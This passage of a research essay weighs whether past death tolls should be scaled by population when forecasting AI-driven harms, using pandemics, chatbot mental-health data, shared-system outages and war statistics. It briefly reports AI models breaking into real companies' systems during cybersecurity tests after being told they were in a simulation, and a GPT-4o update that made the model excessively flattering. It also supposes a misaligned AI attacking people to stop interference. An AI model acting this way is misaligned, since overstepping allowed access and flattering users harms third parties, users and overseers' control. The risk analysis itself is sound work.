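AI may help trained people more. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic ran with 33 PhD-level biologists, those who used its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. According to MCNAIR's review of the company's risk assessment for a later model, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons.

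The Forecasting Research Institute also tested how much the laboratory trial's result changed forecasts of real outbreaks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

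They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% succeed without it. That result would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate would only slightly more than double, even though AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, probably because an attacker has to overcome other obstacles and because the question also covered laboratory accidents.

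### Agents that do not spread

Some biological and chemical agents harm only the people they reach directly. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and none of the victims passed the disease on. The toll of such an attack depends on how much of the agent the attacker has and how many people it reaches.

Suppose an agent covers an area where 10,000 people live and kills one in ten of them. It kills 1,000 people whether the city has 1 million residents or 10 million, as long as the affected area is equally crowded, so b is 0. If the area is twice as crowded, about 2,000 die and b is 1, as with area bombing.

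| Change | Contagious pathogen | Agent that does not spread |
|---|---|---|
| Population doubles at the same density | Toll about doubles | Toll stays the same |
| Attacker releases twice as much | Toll hardly changes once the epidemic takes off | Toll about doubles if the agent reaches twice as many people |
| Twice as many attackers succeed | About twice as many epidemics | About twice as many attacks |

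The amount released can still affect whether an epidemic starts. With a reproduction number of 2, an outbreak that begins with one case has an even chance of dying out early, but one that begins with ten cases has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

An attacker using a non-contagious agent needs more material to kill more people, and advice from an AI model does not supply that material. But a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen can start an epidemic, so if AI even slightly increases the number of people able to carry one out, the expected number of deaths could rise greatly.

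### Harms at a small rate per user

If a product harms a constant share of its users, the number harmed grows in proportion to the number of users, so b is 1 with respect to users. At one death per million users a year, a service with a million users would cause one death a year, and one with a billion would cause 1,000.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. By September 2026 it was more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

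| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Number among 1 billion, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column is only an illustration, because the rates may have changed since 2025. The rows also overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal for rare conditions. If it wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, 240,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false positives.

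None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis, because many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot. In *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany* (Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues, 2026), 6.0% of the 27,102 German adults surveyed reported such thoughts in the previous 12 months. Older World Health Organization surveys found about 2% in both richer and poorer countries, according to *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*.

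OpenAI's figure covers a week and the surveys cover a year, so we can't compare them directly. If 6% of ChatGPT users had suicidal thoughts during a year, and each revealed them to the chatbot in an average of 1.3 weeks, then 0.15% of users would do so in any given week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

To find the number of deaths a chatbot causes, researchers would need to know how many of its users would have died without it:

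D = U × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the death rate among users and r₀ is the rate they would have had without the chatbot. The difference could be positive or negative, because a chatbot may worsen one person's crisis and persuade another to seek help. It could also be too small to notice. Germany has about 124 suicides per million people a year, so one additional death per million would raise the rate by less than 1%.

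Medical records give more detail about individual cases but have the same problem with causation. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at one American medical centre. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to bring on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

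Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. Doctors may also have missed cases because they didn't ask about chatbots. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of the research on AI-associated delusions, concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused the delusions.

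If an AI product harms some of its users, the number harmed can grow much faster than the world's population. ChatGPT's weekly users, for example, increased by at least a quarter in less than a year. Once most people use a product, its number of users can grow only about as fast as the population.

A larger user base can also make a rare harm easier to detect. If a company corrects a fault after 100 deaths come to light, the toll may be similar whether the product has 100 million users or a billion, in which case b is close to 0. OpenAI estimates that its changes in 2025 reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Both faults and corrections like this can reach every user quickly.

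### Failures of shared systems

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike already had a connection to all its customers, so the fault reached them directly, whereas the Code Red worm took hours to spread because each infected machine had to find the next one.

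A shared fault affects roughly s × N people, where N is the number who depend on a type of service and s is the share whose provider has the fault. If N doubles and s stays the same, the number affected doubles, so b is 1. A fault in a product with a small market share can still cause widespread disruption. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

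Relying on a single provider makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose 100 million people depend on a service, and every provider has a 1% chance of failing each year. With one provider, there is a 1% chance that all 100 million lose the service. With ten equal providers that fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only 10 million people. The expected number affected is 1 million a year in both cases.

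The largest failures may matter most for deaths, because when a small provider fails, others can absorb its users. Suppose every hospital can take 20% more patients than usual. If a fault at one provider closes a quarter of hospitals, the others can take in 15% of all patients, which leaves 10% without care. If it closes half, 40% go without care. In this example, doubling the faulty provider's market share quadruples the number of patients without care. Doubling the number of patients and hospitals together only doubles it, so b with respect to population is still 1.

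Businesses already rely heavily on a few AI companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Many products with different names may therefore depend on the same model.

A change to such a model can reach many users within days. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw the update within days, but many users had received it by then. In the medical records that Bergson and colleagues studied, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This does not show that GPT-4o caused them, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

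Using models from several companies may give less protection than the number of companies suggests. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Ten hospitals that use ten different models could therefore make the same error with the same kind of patient.

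The death toll also depends on how closely humans check the AI's work. A fault in a medical model used in every hospital may kill few people if a doctor reviews each recommendation, but it could kill many more if hospitals stop checking because the model is usually right.

### Deliberate pursuit

A drone attack ends when the drones run out, an epidemic can miss people who live in isolation, and a software fault doesn't reach people who don't use the software. An attacker determined to reach everyone could switch methods when one reached its limit, so the limits of any one method would not determine the total toll. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' category of agency risks covers such attackers, whether human or machine.

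Suppose each method of attack kills 80% of the people still alive, whichever methods came before it. Out of 8.3 billion people, 1.66 billion would survive one method and about 66 million would survive three. After 15 methods, the expected number of survivors would be below one. If everyone dies, the toll equals the population and b is 1, even if each method had a fixed capacity.

This argument depends on several premises:

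- The attacker has many methods or can develop new ones, and can still use them after the earlier attacks have damaged factories, power grids and transport.
- The attacker keeps the same aim for as long as the campaign takes.
- Nobody stops the attacker between one method and the next.
- Each method can reach people who survived the others.

The last premise is doubtful because the same people may survive many different attacks. Someone on a remote island with stored food is relatively safe from epidemics, drones and failures of the power grid. If 1% of people are out of reach of every method, 83 million survive no matter how many methods the attacker tries. To kill them, the attacker would have to search for them, which is slow and requires equipment that works far from any city.

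Defenders would also respond. If they have a 30% chance of stopping the attacker after each method, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of using all 15. Some responses, such as arresting the attackers or cutting off an AI's access to data centres, would work against many methods at once. An attacker could avoid this by preparing everything in secret and using all the methods at the same time, but larger preparations are harder to hide.

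The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to carry out mass killings in the 1990s. Its attempts with biological agents killed nobody, so it turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed about 20 people in attacks in 1994 and 1995 before police arrested its leaders. The group had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare, which suggests that persistence achieves little without capability.

More capable AI would weaken that objection, because it could supply expertise in many fields and work without rest. But it would still need either willing human helpers or control over physical equipment. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts cyberattacks, where an AI can act directly within computer systems, with biological attacks, where someone has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Automated laboratories and better robots would narrow this difference.

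Existing AI agents can change tactics when an approach fails, as the agent that chose its own cyberattack targets did. But that agent was persisting in a task a person had assigned, which is different from aiming to kill everyone.

Evidence on whether AI systems might develop harmful aims of their own is limited. In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In some of these incidents, its models broke into real companies' systems after being told they were in a simulation. The models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal their actions.

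An AI with harmful aims might also have no reason to kill everyone. If it attacked people only to prevent them from interfering, it could stop once they were unable to. If disabling a fixed number of military bases and data centres were enough, population growth elsewhere would not raise the toll, and b would be near 0. If the AI regarded every living person as a possible threat and could reach them all, b would be 1.

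## Whether past death tolls should be adjusted for population when judging AI risk

The differences between AI-driven harms lead to an argument against population adjustment, which multiplies a past toll by the growth in population since the event:

1. Population adjustment correctly predicts the size of a future event only if the toll elasticity, b, is near 1.
2. Some AI-driven harms are capacity-limited, so their b is near 0 until the attacker's capacity approaches the number of people within reach.
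3. The capacity behind these harms grows with compute and not with population.
4. Neither the raw toll of a past event nor its population-adjusted toll therefore gives the likely size of these harms.

The first premise follows from the adjustment formula, but it applies only to forecasts. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) divide war deaths by world population to estimate the chance that a random person will die in a war, which requires no assumption about b. A forecast can also be right by luck if something else grew along with population, as armies did in the age of mass conscription. AI weakens the link between population and army size because software can replace recruits.

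The other premises hold for some harms and not for others.

| Harm | Capacity-limited? | Does capacity grow with compute? | Is population adjustment reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | No | Not applicable | Yes, if care and public response are similar |
| Harm to a fixed share of a product's users | No | Not applicable | Only if the number of users is used instead of population |
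| Failure of a shared system | No | Not applicable | Only for the people who depend on the system |
| AI-run fraud and intrusions | Yes, until targets run short | Partly, until money mules or access run short | No |
| AI worm that defenders stop early | Often | Yes, including captured machines | No |
| Autonomous drones | Yes, until targets run short | Hardly, because factories set the limit | No |

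The third premise, as stated, doesn't hold for drones, since their number depends more on factories than on data centres. The conclusion still holds for them, because it requires only that capacity grow separately from population. For an engineered pandemic, the argument fails at the second premise, so the 1918 influenza toll scaled to today's population is a sensible starting point.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that attackers use most of their capacity. The history of war gives some reason to doubt this.

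### A capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year

Suppose that AI gives an attacker the capacity to kill 1 million people in a world of 8 billion, and that this capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has done recently. This is an illustration and not an estimate of any real attacker's means. After t years the capacity is

K = 1 million × 2.5^t

It equals the population when 2.5^t = 8,000, after ln 8,000 / ln 2.5, or about 9.8 years. The table compares the toll in this world with the toll in a world of 16 billion, using the saturation formula, which assumes that strikes hit people at random.

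| Year | Capacity | Toll among 8 billion | Toll among 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 5 | 98 million | 97 million | 97 million |
| 8 | 1.5 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 10 | 9.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 12 | 60 billion | 8.0 billion | 15.6 billion |

For the first eight years, doubling the population raises the toll by 5% or less. By the twelfth year, doubling the population nearly doubles the toll, because there are far more strikes than people. Capacity would match the larger population just nine months after it matched the smaller one.

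World population is now about 3.6 times what it was during the Second World War, so a full adjustment multiplies that war's death toll by 3.6. In the example, capacity grows by the same factor in 17 months. A forecaster who adjusts for eight decades of population growth but ignores those 17 months of capacity growth leaves out an equally large change.

The ten-year figure depends heavily on assuming that capacity grows in proportion to compute. If capacity instead grew as compute^0.1, it would rise by 9.6% a year (2.5^0.1 is about 1.096) and take about 98 years to reach 8 billion. After ten years it would be 2.5 million instead of 9.5 billion.

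In the slower case, capacity still grows more than ten times as fast as population does now. But the raw death toll would be a tolerable guide for a few years, since it would be too low by only about 10% after one year and 37% after five. The faster case also assumes that compute keeps growing at its recent rate for a decade, which would multiply it nearly 10,000-fold.

### Whether defence keeps pace

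Defenders can use compute too. If each year they halved the share of attacks that succeed, the effective capacity in the example would grow only 1.25-fold a year and would take 40 years to match the population. If they cut the share by a factor of 2.5 each year, effective capacity would stay at 1 million.

Most research on this balance concerns cyberattacks, and researchers have not agreed on whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect the balance and the character of cyber conflict. It concludes that there can be no single answer, because AI will improve some aspects of attack and defence, hinder others and leave others unchanged.

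More investment by both sides can favour attackers at one stage and defenders at another, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019. A simple model shows how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 1% of the flaws, attackers have about one to use. If each side finds half, attackers have 25, and if each finds 99%, attackers have about one again. More compute for both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, as long as defenders fix the flaws they find.

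*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which draws on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, warns that the benefit to defenders depends on companies investing in defence. Many organisations are slow to do so. For example, a hospital that installs security updates months late gains little from software that finds flaws in minutes.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI attackers and defenders in contests where each side tries to break into the other's computers while protecting its own. It found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' rate of gaining access and the defenders' success rate when defenders had to keep their systems running, or to do that and also block every intrusion. This is evidence against a large, inevitable advantage for attackers, but it doesn't establish that the two sides are equal. The contests also leave out the slow software updates that help attackers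 in practice.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. At the time, AI systems had only a limited ability to carry out complex attacks on their own, but agents did much more in the campaigns of 2026. Its full report, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), adds that decisions about AI research and deployment can shape which side has the advantage.

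Views in 2026 still differ on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects it to favour defenders because it is good at detection but poor at deception, which attackers need to stay hidden. The National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expect AI's effects on the balance to be potentially significant and difficult to measure. They also compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when connected systems spread faster than security practices. Code Red and Slammer date from that period.

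The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI could increase it. The report also notes that a tool for finding software flaws can help either side, so even work meant for defence may make attackers more capable.

None of this evidence supports adjusting past death tolls for population. Stronger defences slow the growth in the number of people attackers can kill, but they do not make a toll limited by attackers' capacity grow in proportion to population. If defences exactly offset the growth in attackers' means, an attack next year would kill about as many people as a similar attack this year, and the unadjusted toll would be the right forecast.

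### Population as an upper limit

Population still matters to the worst case, because a catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive. But this limit made little difference when Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates when the distribution of war deaths changed. They usually found the same number of changes, at the same dates, after capping each war's deaths at the world population in 2018 or at the time of the war. They think this is because no single war has killed a high proportion of humanity.

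The cap can matter more for the average toll. Clauset found that the sizes of interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the chance of a war killing more than x people shrinks as x^(−0.53). A war is therefore about 30% as likely to kill more than 10x people as to kill more than x. This chance falls so slowly that the average depends on the cap, or maximum possible toll, H, and grows roughly as H^0.47.

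Doubling the population, and with it the cap, would then raise the average toll by about 39%, even if wars below the cap killed no more people than before. The average has an elasticity of 0.47 with respect to population, although b is 0 for nearly every war. This calculation assumes that the power law continues from wars that killed thousands to one that kills everyone, which no data can confirm. But it shows that a larger population can raise the expected toll through the cap alone, though by much less than full adjustment would.

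### Deadlier weapons without a clear rise in war deaths

If the capacity to kill determined the size of wars, they should have become much deadlier since 1800. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes steady increases in the size of armies and the lethality of their weapons between 1861 and 1905. Tanks, bombers and nuclear weapons followed. Yet researchers disagree about whether wars have grown larger, smaller or stayed the same size.

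Clauset tested whether the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 could have come from a process that never changed. "Large" wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. This drop could have happened by chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the chance of a large war stayed constant, 62% contained a period at least as long with as few large wars.

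The test has little power to detect a change, because large wars are rare and vary enormously in size. Clauset calculated that the relative peace after 1940 would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. A moderate rise in the deadliness of wars could be just as hard to detect.

Researchers using other methods have found changes in how deadly wars are. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) analysed 95 interstate wars with a method that considers wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change towards less deadly wars. The University of Oslo's magazine Apollon reports that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950 in both raw and population-adjusted data, which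 suggests a violent period around the world wars rather than a steady trend.

Spagat and van Weezel found evidence of a decline after 1950 when they included civil wars and divided deaths by world population. The result would not hold without the population adjustment. They point out that the distribution of deaths per person can change while the distribution of total deaths does not, and they call this a puzzle. It is less puzzling if b is near 0 for wars, because deaths per person then fall as the population grows.

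The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no long-term decline in how deadly wars are. He estimated that if the world continues to have 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance each century that at least one will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019). Reiter, reviewing the book in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), accepted that interstate wars had not become less frequent between 1816 and the early 2000s, but noted that there had been almost none from 2003 to 2020. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that period.

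Death tolls may understate the growth in weapons' power because better medicine saves more of the wounded. *Is War Declining?*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2021), cites research showing that the number of soldiers wounded for each one killed rose from less than two in 1750 to more than six today. The share of casualties who die would therefore have fallen from more than a third to less than a seventh, so the same number of deaths would now mean more than twice as many casualties. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if medicine has improved and deaths have not fallen, armies may be trying to kill more people than before.

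Medicine cannot account for the whole gap, because a nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people at once. By McNamara's figures, the United States could have killed over 100 million Soviet citizens in the 1960s, but neither side used nuclear weapons, partly because they feared retaliation.

Earlier wars also show that great losses do not require the newest weapons. The Second World War had fewer battle deaths relative to the combined population of the countries involved than the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, according to figures from Braumoeller that Mogensen cites. The armies in Paraguay had neither aircraft nor tanks. The weapons mattered less than how long the two sides were willing to fight and how much of their population they were willing to lose.

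*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* gives a more direct reason to think that decisions during a war matter as much as capacity. It estimates that in each additional year of a war, annual deaths have roughly a 10% chance of at least doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Models without such escalation could not reproduce the observed sizes of wars.

The researchers then forecast the size of hypothetical civil wars in China, India, the United States and Nigeria. They set first-year deaths in proportion to population and multiplied them by a random factor drawn from past wars. The most likely toll was about 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and about 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. But most forecasts for each country ranged from 1,000 to 1 million, so a civil war in a smaller country could easily be deadlier than one in a larger country. Uncertainty about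 escalation affected the forecasts much more than population did, even though the researchers assumed that first-year deaths were proportional to population.

These findings weaken the inference that death tolls will grow as AI increases attackers' capacity. The toll also depends on what share of that capacity they use. A government may win a war, or decide to end it, long before it runs out of weapons. If AI made its army ten times as capable, the government might achieve its aim sooner and with fewer deaths, or it might pursue a larger aim and kill more people.

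The objection is weaker for crime. A fraudster gains from each additional victim and has no reason to stop at a fixed number, so growing capacity should lead to more victims until police or a shortage of money mules or targets limits the fraud. The objection is also weak for an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. For wars between states, though, a forecast that multiplies death tolls by the growth in compute could be as misleading as one that multiplies them by the growth in population.

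### Alternatives to population adjustment

A modest change would be to adjust each class of past event by its own b instead of assuming that b is always 1. A forecaster would use a b of about 1 for respiratory pandemics and about 0 for attacks with a fixed supply of weapons. The forecaster would have to estimate b separately for each mechanism and count only the people it can reach as the population at risk.

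Adjusted tolls are more reliable for recent events. World population has grown about 4.6-fold since 1918, so an error of 0.1 in b changes the adjusted influenza toll by about 16%. It has grown more than thirtyfold since the An Lushan rebellion, so the same error changes that adjusted toll by over 40%.

Adjusting by b alone leaves out growth in capacity. If doubling both the population and the attacker's means would double the toll, as it does in the saturation formula, the adjustment becomes

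D′ = D × (N′/N)^b × (K′/K)^(1−b)

where K is the capacity at the time of the old event and K′ the capacity now. For an event with a b of 0.5, a doubling of population and a tenfold increase in capacity would multiply the toll by about 4.5. Population adjustment would only double it, and the raw toll would not change at all.

The formula works only for fairly small changes, because b rises as capacity approaches the population. It also requires the old and new capacities to be in the same units. A historian can compare two bombing campaigns by tonnage, but there is no obvious way to compare a cavalry army with a million AI agents. For most AI-driven harms, forecasters therefore can't numerically adjust the death tolls of ancient wars, whatever value of b they choose.

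Another option is to model an attacker's capacity directly. The forecaster estimates the attacker's compute, equipment, materials, access and money, finds which would run out first, and then adjusts for defences and for the share of capacity the attacker would use. This method can account for changes that have no precedent, such as drones that no longer need pilots. It can also show which shortage limits the harm, and so which supplies are worth controlling.

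Its weakness is that small changes in the assumptions can change the result enormously. In the ten-year example, varying how much compute growth becomes capacity changed the final capacity almost 4,000-fold. The escalation model of civil wars was easier to check because researchers could compare its output with the recorded sizes of wars since 1946. There is no comparable record of deaths from AI-driven attacks.

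Forecasters could instead judge AI risk without historical death tolls, relying on experiments, detailed scenarios and expert judgement. This would avoid treating events such as an eighth-century rebellion as evidence about AI risk. But expert judgement can be badly wrong too. For example, the median forecast of how many AI-assisted novices would succeed in the biology laboratory trial was about five times too high.

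Dropping the historical record would also discard evidence that doesn't depend on old weapons. Past pandemics are still the best guide to how an engineered one might spread, and adjusting their death tolls for population is reasonable. Wars are a poor guide to what AI-equipped attackers could do, but they show how often governments use far less force than their weapons allow. Anyone modeling AI's capacity for harm needs to estimate that restraint, and can do so from history without adjusting any death toll for population.
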